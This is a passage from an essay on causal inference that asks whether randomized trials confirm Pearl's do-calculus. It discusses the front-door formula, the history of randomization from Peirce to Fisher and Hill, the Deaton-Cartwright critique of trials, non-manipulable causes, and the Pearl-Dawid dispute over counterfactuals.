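Gentzel and colleagues tried seven methods on 37 data sets. Some came from real trials that they had thinned in this way, and others came from simulators, computer systems such as databases and web servers, and real records with an artificial outcome attached. The methods did well overall, with errors that typically centred on zero. On the real trials they performed about equally well, except for propensity-score matching, whose results varied most. The methods differed much more on the records with artificial outcomes, which suggests that those benchmarks may exaggerate how much the choice of method matters in practice.

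This is good evidence that the estimators work when the analyst has the right confounder, but much weaker evidence for the rules behind them. The thinned data contain only people whose treatment was randomly assigned, so the procedure cannot detect whether patients respond differently when a doctor chooses their treatment. Gentzel and colleagues prove that thinning produces, on average, the kind of data that the potential-outcome framework assumes. A bad result would therefore be evidence against the estimator, not against the framework.

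Cell biology could provide a harder test. In a gene-perturbation experiment, biologists disable particular genes and measure how the activity of other genes changes. A graph fitted to undisturbed cells would make many separate predictions about such an experiment, so one lucky match would matter less than it does with the job-training data. Gentzel and colleagues list Perturb-Seq, which does this in single cells, among the sources of paired observational and experimental data. They warn that directly comparable pairs are scarce, and that differences in setting or in how variables are defined can spoil the comparison.

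### The front-door formula

Researchers could have made almost every calculation so far without the do-operator. LaLonde published nine years before Pearl's 1995 paper on causal diagrams, and the later work on his data mostly uses potential outcomes. Trials would better support the graphical theory in particular if they confirmed a prediction that people would probably not have reached without graphs.

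The front-door formula is the best-known candidate. The adjustment formula needs a record of the confounder, but the front-door formula can do without one if the treatment works entirely through some intermediate variable. In the textbook example, an unmeasured gene makes people both more likely to smoke and more likely to get lung cancer. Suppose that smoking causes cancer only by leaving tar in the lungs, and that the gene has no effect on tar except through smoking. Write X for smoking, Z for tar and Y for cancer. Then:

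P(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(z|x) Σ_x′ P(y|x′, z) P(x′)

The first factor, P(z|x), gives the effect of smoking on tar, which the gene does not confound. The inner sum, taken over both smokers and non-smokers (x′), gives the effect of tar on cancer, using the ordinary adjustment formula with smoking as the confounder. Combining these effects gives the effect of smoking on cancer without measuring the gene.

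In *The Book of Why*, Pearl and Dana Mackenzie suggest that this method might one day seriously compete with randomized trials, but Imbens doubts it. The statistician David Freedman had objected that the gene might affect tar directly, that smoking might cause cancer in other ways, and that nobody can accurately measure tar in living people. Imbens adds that a hazardous workplace might cause both tar and cancer. Pearl and Mackenzie replied that they had no quarrel with Freedman about this example and would defer to cancer specialists. Imbens thinks that if nobody will defend the assumptions in the favourite example, there are probably few convincing examples elsewhere.

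*Front-Door Versus Back-Door Adjustment With Unmeasured Confounding* (Glynn and Kashin, 2018) comes closest to testing the front-door formula. It uses another job-training study, in which the treatment was signing up, the intermediate variable was enrolling, and the outcome was later earnings. If nobody can enrol without signing up, the formula is simple for the people who signed up. It estimates the effect of signing up by multiplying the share who enrolled by the difference in earnings between those who enrolled and those who didn't. For example, if 60% enrolled and later earned $2,000 more than the others who signed up, the estimate would be $1,200.

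For this to be right, enrollees and no-shows must be alike apart from the training. That's hard to believe, since some people don't show up because they have found a job. Glynn and Kashin acknowledge that the assumptions do not hold for job training, but they show that the formula can still be useful because its bias is sometimes smaller than that of ordinary adjustment, as it was in this study. In a companion paper, which also examines early voting in Florida, they add a difference-in-differences step and report that the combined method can recover the trial's result.

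This is encouraging for anyone evaluating a training programme, but it is weak evidence about the theory. Everybody agrees that the graph is wrong, so a failure to match the trial result would not have refuted the formula. A match shows only that the bias was small or that the extra step removed it.

Imbens complains more broadly that the main books on causal graphs contain no substantive empirical examples, only "toy" models, and that the methods can look like "a set of solutions in search of problems". Economists quickly adopted other imported techniques because those came with detailed applications. Researchers can use a graph to answer a causal question once they have specified how the world works, but Imbens thinks specifying this is the hard part.

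Pearl (2020), in *On Imbens's Comparison of Two Approaches to Empirical Economics*, concedes that there is "much truth" in this. He blames economists, who he says never tried graphs because they were repeatedly told that graphs were confusing and ill-defined, whereas in epidemiology graphs became a second language. He compares the economists' experimental programmes to a fleet exploring the Atlantic in leaky boats without a compass. He adds that nobody can objectively verify the results of the natural experiments economists are so proud of.

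The last remark is fair. A persuasive application is not the same as a prediction that a trial has confirmed, and LaLonde's successors show that the potential-outcome tradition also has a mixed record when checked against trials. But Pearl is explaining why few economists use graphs. In his reply, he doesn't name a case in which someone used a graph to make a surprising prediction that a trial then confirmed.

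### What a failed prediction refutes

If there were such a case and the prediction failed, it still might not count against the do-operator, because the calculus derives an effect only on the assumption that the graph is correct. In a 2015 reply to the statisticians David Cox and Nanny Wermuth, Pearl himself says that the calculus is for working out the effects of interventions from assumptions already in the graph, not for inferring causality.

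Predicting a trial's result from the conditional also requires accurate data, an estimator that suits them, a sound trial, and the same people and treatment in both the data and the trial. If the prediction and the result disagree, at least one of these requirements has not been met or the graph is wrong. Nobody in these disputes proposes giving up the adjustment formula. In the job-training case, people have blamed missing confounders and methods that assumed linear relationships where the groups barely overlapped. In the clinical cases, they have blamed patients and treatment conditions that didn't match the trial's.

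In the better cases, there is separate evidence against the graph, so blaming it for a failed prediction is not just a way to protect the theory. The placebo test cast doubt on the survey comparisons without using the trial's estimate of the programme's effect. The trial can also discriminate between graphs that people wrote down for other reasons. Okubo (2026) shows this with the same job-training data in *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls*. He ran the analysis with 256 different sets of control variables and got effects from about −$8,500 to +$1,700. The negative estimates came from analyses that left out earlier earnings. Only one of his three candidate graphs permits leaving them out, and he knows of no account of how people entered the programme that would justify it. Under the other two graphs, the estimates ran from about $1,000 to $1,400, which is compatible with the trial once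 both refer to the same group of men.

Okubo's simulations also show the limits of this. When he added a confounder that was missing from every candidate graph, all the estimates shifted together. The intervals from the otherwise correct graph never contained the true effect, and none of the internal checks detected the problem. He thinks the job-training data may have the same problem.

No trial can refute the calculus itself, because it consists of theorems, but a trial could in principle refute the claim that real interventions resemble surgery on equations. Cox and Wermuth doubted that claim, thinking it unlikely that a "virtual intervention" accurately represents a proper intervention in a given real situation. Pearl responded by inviting them to try the calculus on problems whose answers they already knew, or on a computer simulation, which like his guessing game would test only the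 algebra.

So the record is weaker support than it might seem for premise 4, that successful predictions are part of how we know the formalism captured causation. The number of hits is not very informative, because every miss has another explanation and some of the hits may be luck. The pattern of hits and misses is better evidence. If interventions do work roughly like surgery, calculations should come out right when the analyst has the relevant confounders and copies the trial closely, and become erratic when she doesn't. By and large, this is what happens. But the potential-outcome and decision-theoretic schools expect the same pattern, so it supports what the three schools have in common and gives very little support to graphs in particular. To match this, a theory of goals would need a way to tell which of its predictions should succeed before the results came in, but it would not need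 a long list of confirmed predictions.

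## Whether the trial is independent of the theory it tests

Premise 2 of the argument is that people can run a randomized trial and read its result without the mathematical formalism. If they can't, a match between a prediction and a trial is less impressive, because both depend on the same theory. Experimenters were randomizing more than a century before Pearl introduced the do-operator, which supports the premise. But Pearl holds that a trial has authority only because it carries out what the do-operator describes, and other critics doubt that trials deserve any special authority.

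### Randomizing before the theory

In *On Small Differences in Sensation* (1885), the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce and his student Joseph Jastrow tested whether some differences in pressure are too small for anyone to feel. One man rested a finger on an adapted post-office scale while the other increased the weight and then reduced it, or did the reverse. A shuffled pack of red and black cards decided the order, and the subject had to say which order he had felt. In 1,560 trials with small weights, Jastrow felt no preference for either answer, yet he was right about two-thirds of the time. They concluded that there was no threshold. They used cards for a practical reason. If the operator had chosen the order himself, the subject might have guessed his habits.

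Jamison (2015), in *A Controlled History of Randomized Assignment in Social Science*, calls this the first known use of random assignment, though a World Bank history describes an earlier double-blind trial of a homeopathic salt remedy on 100 volunteers. Around the same time as Peirce, the French physician Charles Richet tested for telepathy by having people guess the suits of randomly drawn cards. They guessed correctly 789 times out of 2,927, when chance alone would give about 732. *The origin of randomization* quotes the philosopher Ian Hacking, who thought psychic research took up the method so early because nobody knew what might cause the results to vary and everybody had reason to suspect fraud. He thought randomizing makes more sense the less theory there is behind a question.

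The modern trial adds a control group. Jamison finds that this kind of trial appeared in four fields, including agriculture and clinical medicine, between 1924 and 1931, probably independently. Neyman had introduced potential outcomes in 1923, but Fisher, who did the most to spread randomization, justified it without using potential outcomes in his books of 1925 and 1935 and an article of 1926.

Fisher worked at an agricultural research station, where variation in the soil made fertilizers hard to compare. Two plots give different yields even with the same fertilizer, and an experimenter can measure this variation by comparing plots treated alike. She needs to know whether that measurement also describes the soil differences between plots treated differently. It may not if she lays out the fertilizers in a regular pattern, because the pattern may happen to follow the soil. If she places them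 at random, Fisher wrote in 1926, "no distinction can creep in" between the two kinds of comparison, so the variation among plots treated alike gives a valid estimate of the error.

In 1935 Fisher added a test that needs only counting. He applied it to an experiment with 15 pairs, in which the two members of each pair got different treatments. The differences within pairs added up to 314. If the treatments were equivalent, chance alone decided the sign of each difference. There are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 ways to assign the signs, and 863 of them give a total of at least 314. Doubling this to include equally extreme negative totals gives a probability of 5.3%.

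The only causal idea in Fisher's test is its null hypothesis, that each unit would have had the same outcome under the other treatment. This is a statement about potential outcomes in ordinary words, and the test doesn't require a graph, a structural equation or the do-operator. In *Fisher's Game with the Devil*, Senn (1994) reviewed Fisher's correspondence on randomization and judged his views coherent and still relevant to clinical trials.

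Medicine relied on even less theory. Historians usually date the rise of the medical trial from the British Medical Research Council's test of streptomycin for tuberculosis, published in 1948. The first part of *The problematic history of randomised controlled trials* notes that, until recently, they credited the trial's statistician, Austin Bradford Hill, with embracing Fisher's theory. In the second part, Matthews (2026) argues that Hill never properly grasped it. Hill randomized to stop doctors from influencing who got the drug, whether by favouring some patients or by overcorrecting to avoid favouring them. He had found Karl Pearson's statistics lectures "mathematical and entirely over my head". A year before his death, he still suspected that treating every other patient would count as random if doctors did it strictly. Matthews thinks medicine lost something as a result, because Hill's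 textbook never explained how randomization also deals with unknown biases and small samples.

That is strong historical evidence for premise 2. Hill could design a trial, and doctors could accept its result, without even Fisher's mathematics. Rubin did not extend potential outcomes until 1974, and the do-operator followed in the 1990s.

### Pearl's reversal

Pearl does not dispute these dates, but he thinks Fisher's farmer could have asked his question about the whole field before anyone had a method for answering it. The do-operator expresses the quantity the farmer wanted to know, and random assignment is useful because it physically does what the operator describes. So Pearl writes that the trial "earns its legitimacy by mimicking the do-operator, not the other way around". In his view, a causal graph and ordinary records are just as legitimate if they lead to the same quantity. He thinks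 they even have an advantage, because the records describe people in their natural habitat rather than in an artificial experiment.

He also argues from history that if our idea of a causal effect had anything to do with randomized experiments, people would have invented them 500 years before Fisher.

One reader objected that Pearl had things backwards, since a model should imitate reality. Another replied that do(x) only represents, in the model, someone acting in the world. This seems the best way to understand Pearl. The trial and the operator both correspond to the same thing, an intervention, and neither has to copy the other.

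The argument about the 500 years is weaker than it sounds. Jamison reports that the idea of assigning treatments at random goes back hundreds of years, even if the practice doesn't. The same reasoning would also show that causal concepts had nothing to do with Pearl's do-operator, since people had those concepts for millennia before the 1990s. Pearl could answer that he was writing down a concept people already had, but a defender of trials could say that Fisher was refining what cooks and farmers had always done when they tried things to see what would happen.

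### History, meaning and justification

Pearl's slogan could be a claim about whether the trial or the theory came first, what causal words mean, or why anyone should believe a trial or a theory.

The randomized trial came before the do-operator, and the idea of intervening came before both. Pearl's account in the interview *Causal Inference* supports this. He credits the economist Trygve Haavelmo with first asserting, in 1943, that an economist who writes down an equation has an experiment in mind. Robert Strotz and Herman Wold turned this idea into a procedure in 1960 by removing equations, and Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines did the same in 1991 by removing arrows from causal graphs. The do-operator therefore developed from imagined experiments, although not randomized ones.

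Pearl's opponents on the question of meaning include the statistician Andrew Gelman. His blog post *Causal Inference* recommends understanding an observational study by comparing it to a hypothetical controlled experiment. To study whether exercise affects lung cancer, he would first imagine assigning people different amounts of exercise, then ask how those who choose to exercise differ from those who don't. Pearl replied in the comments that most progress in the field came after researchers stopped explaining causal claims in terms of trials. Pearl is probably right about ordinary speech, since someone can understand "the frost killed the beans" without having heard of a trial. But Gelman's advice is about analysing data, and someone could follow it while agreeing with Pearl about what causal claims mean.

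Premise 2 does not depend on either of these disputes. A test invented after a theory can still be independent of it, and the prediction can be stated without causal vocabulary. In the hospital example, the confounder graph predicted that the recovery rates in the two arms would differ by 20 percentage points, which a clerk can check.

The premise does need a reason to trust the trial that doesn't rest on the formalism. Fisher gave one, and Hill gave a cruder one. Pearl's derivation adds another reason, but the earlier arguments don't depend on it. "Earns its legitimacy" is therefore too strong if it means that nobody was entitled to believe a trial before the 1990s.

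However, all these arguments share one assumption of the ideal trial, that the coin toss affects the outcome only through the treatment. If the people running the experiment took better care of one group, Fisher's counting would mislead as badly as Pearl's surgery. So the trial still depends on a belief about causes, even though it doesn't depend on the do-operator.

### Deaton and Cartwright's case against special status

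The economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright press this point in *Reflections on Randomized Control Trials* (2018), where they apply Cartwright's motto, "No causes in, no causes out", to trials as much as to any other method. Random assignment doesn't guarantee that the two arms stay comparable afterwards. Their main paper, *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, mentions a large trial of hormone replacement therapy in which side effects revealed their assignment to nearly half of the women taking the treatment, but to only a small percentage of those on placebo. Someone reading that trial has to judge whether knowing affected the result. Cook (2018), in *Twenty-six assumptions that have to be met*, lists what a single experiment needs to count as a "gold standard".

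These are ordinary beliefs about side effects and human behaviour, which rival theorists of causation can share. They limit premise 2 without refuting it.

Deaton and Cartwright's best-known complaint is the one about chance differences between the groups. They write the difference between the two arms as a sum:

difference between arms = average effect of the treatment + net imbalance in all other causes

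Deaton and Cartwright compare the trial to an archer who misses by two feet to the left half the time and two feet to the right the other half, because randomizing makes the last term zero only on average. The archer's shots are unbiased even though he never hits the target. They also suggest that a single unbalanced gene, out of billions of possibilities in the genome, might spoil a result. William Gosset, a brewer at Guinness and a friend of Fisher's, had argued long before that carefully balanced layouts gave more precise answers than random ones. Deaton and Cartwright think he was right about precision, but they say Fisher's approach won because randomizing lets an experimenter calculate how far off the estimate is likely to be.

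The statistician Stephen Senn, in *Being a statistician means never having to say you are certain* (2018), agrees with the calculation and thinks it answers the complaint. He points out that a trial's standard error already allows for imbalance, and would be too large if the groups were perfectly balanced. He says the example of the gene assumes that a rare event has already happened. The chance of rolling six sixes in a row is 1 in 46,656, even though it would be 1 in 6 if the first five rolls had already been sixes.

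Senn has the stronger argument here, provided the standard error is right. Deaton and Cartwright simulated a treatment that helps a few people enormously but has an average effect of zero in the wider population. With 25 people in each arm, a standard test wrongly found an effect 14% of the time, when it should have done so 5% of the time. Senn ran his own simulation and got 4%. He suspects the results differ because he tested whether the treatment does nothing to the people in the trial, while they tested whether its effect averages zero in the population those people came from.

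The problem also turns up in published work. Deaton and Cartwright cite Alwyn Young's reanalysis of 53 economics papers based on trials. When he used Fisher's kind of test, 30 to 40% of the individual effects reported as significant no longer were. Reading a trial therefore takes some statistical theory, which experts can get wrong, but that theory is about chance, not causal graphs. The argument continues in *Randomisation in Clinical Trials* (2026), a paper for the Royal Statistical Society in which Senn grants that critics are right "in a sense" to say that a long-run average isn't relevant to the case in hand.

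They also complain that results do not carry over to new places. Several governments pay poor families if their children attend school. Deaton and Cartwright cite 29 estimates of the effect on attendance, which range from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 38. The payments can work only where there are schools close enough to attend and parents who don't object to them. Even in the same place, an effect can change with scale. Fertilizer may raise the income of the few farmers in a trial, but if every farmer uses it, the larger harvest can lower the price and leave them all worse off.

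Senn accepts that this is a limitation, but thinks it matters less in medicine, where differences in how patients respond are usually smaller than the main effect. Pearl answers that he and Elias Bareinboim have worked out mathematically when a result from one population applies to another. Deaton and Cartwright recommend that work, but note that researchers who use it must know which mechanisms are the same in both populations, and they can't learn this from a trial in only one of them.

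Some defenders weigh the alternatives differently. Raudenbush (2018), in *On randomized experimentation in education*, holds that other studies are credible only as far as they approximate random assignment. Imbens (2018), in *Comments On*, says experiments have played a large part in making economics more credible since the 1980s. Deaton and Cartwright reply that trials are sometimes the best method but often are not. Their example is a machine that oxygenates the blood of newborn babies with failing lungs. Its inventors had cut the death rate from 80% to 20% by informed trial and error, but researchers still ran randomized trials. In the second trial, four of the ten babies given conventional care died, while none of the nine on the machine did.

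Premise 2 can survive all of this, because it requires that trials be usable by people who disagree, not that they be the best way to estimate an effect. Deaton and Cartwright's own example supports this. A school administrator believes that family background matters and school quality doesn't. She would learn most by sending deprived children to the supposedly good schools and privileged children to the supposedly bad ones. But her result would not persuade anyone who started with different beliefs, so she might do better to randomize. They write that trials "are valuable when your opponents do not share your prior", meaning your beliefs beforehand.

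They add that this agreement may not last. Once the result is in, a critic can always say that an unlucky draw left some important cause unbalanced. A larger trial or a repetition makes that excuse less plausible, but it costs money.

### Thermometers and trials

The history of temperature, as told in Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004), shows how an instrument can be worth trusting before anyone has a theory that explains it. Deaton and Cartwright recommend the book as a study of how scientific claims become credible. Early experimenters faced a circular problem. To check that mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, they needed to know the temperature, and for that they already needed a reliable thermometer.

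The people who first measured temperature started from their own sense of hot and cold, which was good enough to show that liquid in a tube generally rose when things got hotter. The tube turned out to be more consistent than the skin, so they used it to correct their sensations. For example, lukewarm water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one, but the tube gives one reading.

In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault compared types of thermometer without assuming any theory of heat, by checking only whether instruments of the same type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed much more closely. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined temperature using thermodynamics, which let physicists work out small corrections to the air thermometer. Chang calls this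 process epistemic iteration. People use an imperfect standard to gain knowledge, and then use that knowledge to improve the standard.

Trials fit the pattern fairly well, because experimenters trusted them first and later used theory to correct their methods. Fisher's work showed what was wrong with treating every other patient. In 2008 David Freedman used potential outcomes to show that a common way of adjusting trial results introduces a bias in finite samples. Causal graphs explain why adjusting for severity measured after treatment began would ruin the hospital's trial. None of these corrections changes the simple comparison between the arms of an ideal trial, so a theorist can accept them all and still use that comparison as a test. If a causal theory's supporters had to reinterpret most trial results to make the theory fit, the trial would no longer be independent in any useful sense.

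The comparison is weakest at Regnault's step. Two good thermometers in the same bath should agree, but two trials of school payments take place in different countries, so their results may differ because the effect itself differs. Researchers could split one large trial at random and compare the halves, but both halves would share any fault in the blinding or the follow-up. Trust in trials therefore depends more on the argument for randomizing, and less on agreement between results, than trust in thermometers did.

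Our ability to judge goal-directedness may still be where our ability to judge temperature was when people tested water by putting a hand in it. People readily agree, without any theory, that a cat scratching at a door wants to go out. A procedure that began from such judgements and proved more consistent than they are would be a start, even if nobody could yet explain why it worked.

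## Causal claims that no trial can check

A trial needs a treatment that someone can assign, and it shows an effect only by comparing groups. Researchers also use structural causal models to answer questions that no trial can settle, such as how obesity, which nobody can assign, affects the heart, or whether a particular patient would have recovered without her medicine. If trials are part of the reason to believe the formalism, it matters whether they also support claims like these.

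### Causes nobody can assign

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, argued that only something that could in principle be a treatment in an experiment can be a cause. He compared explanations of a student's good exam result. "She was coached by her teacher" compares her result with the one she would have had without the coaching. "She is a woman", in Holland's view, means only that women did better than men. It can't be compared with what would have happened otherwise, because nothing could change that and leave her the same student. "She studied" is harder to classify, because stopping her from studying is different from her choosing not to. Holland and Rubin made up the motto "no causation without manipulation" for this position.

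Some questions about such attributes still satisfy the rule. In the textbook *Causal Inference*, Hernán and Robins consider an employer who decides whom to interview after seeing applicants' photographs. The relevant cause is the employer's perception that an applicant is obese, which a researcher could vary by changing the photograph. The same approach works for perceived race.

The effect of obesity on the heart is harder to define. Hernán and Robins imagine a man called Zeus who gains 20 kg between the ages of 35 and 40. He has a fatal heart attack at 49 if he gains the weight by exercising less, but not if he gains it by eating more. So nobody can say what would happen if Zeus gained 20 kg without specifying how he gains it, and the answer then describes the effect of exercising less or eating more. Hernán and Robins accept that no description of a treatment is complete. Nobody needs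 to specify whether a runner goes clockwise or anticlockwise round the park, because experts agree that the direction makes no difference, though they could be wrong.

*Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that under this rule, obesity, high blood pressure and inherited cancer genes could no longer count as causes, and epidemiologists would end up studying only interventions. Hernán and Robins would still count the genes as causes, since they think the effects of genetic variants were well enough defined even before anyone could edit a gene.

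In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, Pearl (2018) replies that the rule confuses a state with the means of producing it. He defines do(obesity) as the smallest change that would set a person's obesity to a given level without altering anything else, as if "Lady Nature" had made the change. Nobody can change the pressure in a tyre without changing the temperature, the volume or the amount of air, yet people sensibly discuss how tyre pressure affects the ride. Pearl says that blood pressure would have no well-defined effect on any organ by Hernán's standard.

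On this view, the two versions of Zeus differ in something besides weight, perhaps fitness, and do(obesity) holds that other factor fixed. This gives the question a definite meaning within a model. But tyre pressure is a single quantity that physicists understand well, while Pearl concedes that obesity is a bundle of factors, some of them hard to measure. One would like to test whether the bundle has an effect of its own, apart from the diet and exercise behind it.

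### Pearl's indirect test

Pearl (2019), in *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, explains how such a quantity could be used and tested. Suppose a study found that cholesterol has no effect on life expectancy. Then no diet, including any not yet invented, could lengthen life by lowering cholesterol, and a diet that did lengthen life would have to work in some other way.

Pearl tests a claim like this by randomizing something people can assign that influences the thing they can't, such as a diet that affects weight. Suppose health-conscious people are more likely to diet and also less likely to get heart disease for reasons other than diet, and nobody has measured health-consciousness. If the diet affects the heart only through weight, and there are no other confounders, this is the front-door graph, with dieting in place of smoking and obesity in place of tar.

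In an invented set of records, half of the people diet, and 20% of dieters and 60% of non-dieters are obese. Their rates of heart disease are:

| | Obese | Not obese |
|---|---|---|
| Dieters | 20% | 10% |
| Non-dieters | 40% | 30% |

Under this graph, adjusting for dieting removes the confounding between obesity and heart disease:

- P(disease | do(obese)) = 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 40% = 30%
- P(disease | do(not obese)) = 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30% = 20%

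So obesity raises the risk by 10 points, which no trial can check directly. But the front-door formula combines these figures with the diet's effect on weight to predict the result of a trial that randomizes the diet:

- P(disease | do(diet)) = 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 20% = 22%
- P(disease | do(no diet)) = 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 20% = 26%

The trial should find that the diet lowers the risk by 4 points, even though the risk in the records is 24 points lower for dieters (12% against 36%). If the trial found a drop of 15 points, something in the graph would be wrong, and we would have no reason left to believe the figure of 10. Glynn and Kashin used a trial to judge a front-door estimate of a treatment's effect, whereas Pearl uses one to support a claim about the variable in the middle. He compares this to the discovery of Neptune, which astronomers inferred from an anomaly in the path of Uranus.

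Failing this test would be more informative than passing it. If obesity were harmless and the damage came from an inflammation that always accompanies it, the records and the diet trial would look exactly the same as if obesity did the damage. But removing the fat and leaving the inflammation would do no good.

*Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* quotes Yanovski and colleagues' suggestion to randomize people to weight-loss methods that work through different mechanisms. If health improved by about the same amount with each method, weight loss would be the likely reason. Inflammation could still be the cause, but only if every method reduced it along with the weight.

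### A drug that affects everyone or no one

Claims about individuals are harder to test because nobody can observe both of a patient's potential outcomes, the one with treatment and the one without it. Holland called this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference."

Let X be 1 if a patient takes a drug and Y be 1 if she recovers. Let U be the toss of a fair coin that nobody can see. Compare two models:

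- **Inert model:** Y = U. The coin decides who recovers, and the drug does nothing.
- **Two-way model:** Y = 1 exactly when X and U differ. The drug cures half of the patients and stops the other half from recovering.

| | Inert, no drug | Inert, drug | Two-way, no drug | Two-way, drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U = 0 | Stays ill | Stays ill | Stays ill | Recovers |
| U = 1 | Recovers | Recovers | Recovers | Stays ill |

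Half of the patients recover in every column, so a trial of any size will find a recovery rate of about 50% in both arms, whichever model is true. The average causal effect is zero in both models, but the drug affects nobody in the inert model and everybody in the two-way model. Suppose a patient took the drug and recovered. Under the inert model she would have recovered without it, and under the two-way model she would have stayed ill.

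Comparing men with women, or old with young, won't help unless the coin is related to sex or age. Ordinary records won't help either if patients choose the drug without regard to the coin.

Treating the same patient twice might distinguish the two models. If her coin keeps its value for life, and she takes the drug in one episode of illness but not in the next, her outcome will change under the two-way model and stay the same under the inert model. But if the coin is flipped again for each episode, her record will look random under both. People assume a similar constancy whenever they flick a light switch and conclude that it turned on the light. Holland thinks the assumption is often reasonable, but that nobody can be certain of it.

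### Whether to give up counterfactuals

In *Causal inference without counterfactuals*, Dawid (2000) objects to relying on such claims. He argues that nobody can observe a counterfactual or check an assumption about one, yet conclusions may depend on such assumptions. He endorses what he calls Jeffreys's Law, the principle that models no observation can distinguish should lead to the same inferences. The inert and two-way models break this rule because they give different answers about how many patients the drug affects. Dawid's decision-maker needs to know only her chance of recovery with the drug and without it, which is 50% either way.

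Pearl (2000), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, distinguishes two kinds of empiricist. A pragmatic empiricist insists on asking testable questions but will use any theory that helps to answer them. A dogmatic empiricist insists that every symbol and every step in the theory must also refer to something testable. Pearl says that a strict dogmatist would have to give up negative numbers, because nobody can observe a negative quantity on its own. He later defended do(obesity) by comparing it to the complex numbers that mathematicians use to prove facts about ordinary numbers.

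Pearl gives a good defence of counterfactuals as tools. The potential-outcome proof that randomizing reveals the average causal effect refers to each patient's outcomes both with and without the drug, but people can check its conclusion. A conclusion about how many patients the drug affects, however, is itself untestable. By Pearl's own standard, a pragmatic empiricist shouldn't expect a single trial to show how many.

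Pearl thinks further data could answer the question "my headache has gone; was it the aspirin?", which he treats as shorthand for a prediction about the next headache. Researchers could follow people through many headaches and see whether those who once got better after aspirin benefit from it more than average. As with the coin, this works only if whatever made the difference stays the same from one headache to the next. Pearl says that condition is also testable in principle.

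He also poses a dilemma for Dawid. If a conclusion has no practical consequences, getting it wrong does no harm, and if it has consequences, people can use them to test it. Courts are a counterexample. *Causes of Effects* (2021) points out that lawsuits often depend on whether an injury would have happened without the exposure. A patient who took the drug and stayed ill has a claim for damages under the two-way model but not under the inert model. The verdict matters to her, but later events may never show whether it was right.

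The dispute has lasted more than 25 years. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) traces it to Pearl's view, which Dawid denies, that adding enough unobserved variables can make any probabilistic causal model deterministic. Dawid can stop at the 50% chance of recovery, but Pearl has to add something like the coin, and the data don't determine how it connects to the drug.

### Keeping to one world at a time

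Richardson and Robins keep potential outcomes but try to avoid assumptions that no experiment could check. They make no "cross-world" assumptions, which connect what would happen to a patient under one treatment with what would happen to her under another. They also object that Pearl's independent random terms let researchers calculate quantities that no randomized experiment on the observed variables could measure. One example is how a patient on a drug would fare if her blood pressure were what it would have been *without* the drug.

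Their alternative, the single-world intervention graph, splits the treatment in two. In the hospital example, one half represents the treatment the doctor would have chosen, and the arrow from severity points to it. The other half represents the treatment the experimenter imposes, and the arrow to recovery starts there. Both can occur in a single course of events, because the doctor can form an intention just before the experimenter overrides it.

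A hospital could test the assumption that severity is the only confounder by having doctors write down what they would prescribe before a coin toss decides who gets the drug. If the assumption is true, patients with mild illness who get the drug should recover equally often whether or not their doctor had meant to prescribe it. The trial could show that they don't, so the assumption can be tested, but only with patients in a trial.

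The drawback of a single-world graph is that it gives no way to choose between the inert and two-way models. Someone who uses such a graph can calculate that half of the patients recover under either treatment, but not how many patients the drug affects.

### What trials and records reveal together

Researchers can often put limits on how many individuals a treatment affects. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) explains that even experimental data generally won't give an exact figure without strong further assumptions. Call a patient *helped* if she recovers with the drug but would not have recovered without it, and *harmed* if the reverse is true. With trial data alone, the share who are helped has these limits:

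- It is at least the difference in recovery between the arms, or zero if the drug does worse.
- It is at most the share who recover with the drug, and at most the share who fail to recover without it.

For the coin, these limits are 0% and 50%, and one model gives 0% while the other gives 50%. In the hospital trial, where 70% recovered with the drug and 50% without it, the drug helps between 20% and 50% of patients. Since the average effect is +20 points, it harms between 0% and 30%.

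*Causes of Effects* shows that measuring more about patients can narrow the range. Only 30% of the hospital's mild patients fail to recover without the drug, so it can help at most 30% of them. Among severe patients, the limit is 50%. Half of the patients have mild cases, so the overall maximum falls to 40%.

*Personalized Decision Making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2022) combines trial results with records of people who chose their own treatment. In its invented example, a trial of a drug for a deadly disease finds the same survival rates for men and women, 49% with the drug and 21% without it. In a later survey, 70% of each sex choose to take the drug. Among men, 70% survive whether or not they take it. Among women, 27% of those who take it survive, compared with 70% of those who don't.

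When men choose for themselves, 70% survive, but only 21% would survive if nobody took the drug. So at least 49% of men survive because they took it. That is also the maximum, since only 49% survive when everyone takes it. Every man who survives with the drug would therefore have died without it, and the drug would kill the 21% who would have survived without it.

Among women, the drug could help only those who took it and survived (19% of all women) and those who refused it and died (9%), so it helps at most 28%. But the trial found that the drug raised women's survival rate by 28 percentage points, which is possible only if it helps all of these women and harms none.

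The calculation assumes that people respond to the drug the same way whether they choose it or a trial assigns it. Mueller and Pearl acknowledge that clinical experts rarely rely on this assumption, because taking part in a study can change a patient's fears and expectations. The calculation also assumes that the survey and the trial draw on the same population.

Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call this approach to treatment "dangerously misguided". According to *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023), one danger is that when the outcome is death, a policy that gives extra weight to counterfactual harm will generally let more people die. The drug saves 49 men in every 100 and kills 21. A doctor who thinks killing a patient is three times as bad as failing to save one would withhold it from all men, and 28 more in every 100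 would die.

Nor do doctors need counterfactuals to notice the danger to men. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) argues that Mueller and Pearl gave the survey data only to their own side. It proves that, under their minimal assumptions, the two approaches always agree about harm when both use the same data. Simple arithmetic on the example shows how this can happen. The trial's 49% survival with the drug averages over men who would have chosen it and men who would have avoided it. The choosers make up 70% of the men and survive 70% of the time with the drug. They account for the whole 49%, so none of the avoiders can survive with it. The other figures follow in the same way:

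| Survival | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Men who would choose it | 70% | 0% |
| Men who would avoid it | 0% | 70% |
| Women who would choose it | 27% | 0% |
| Women who would avoid it | 100% | 70% |

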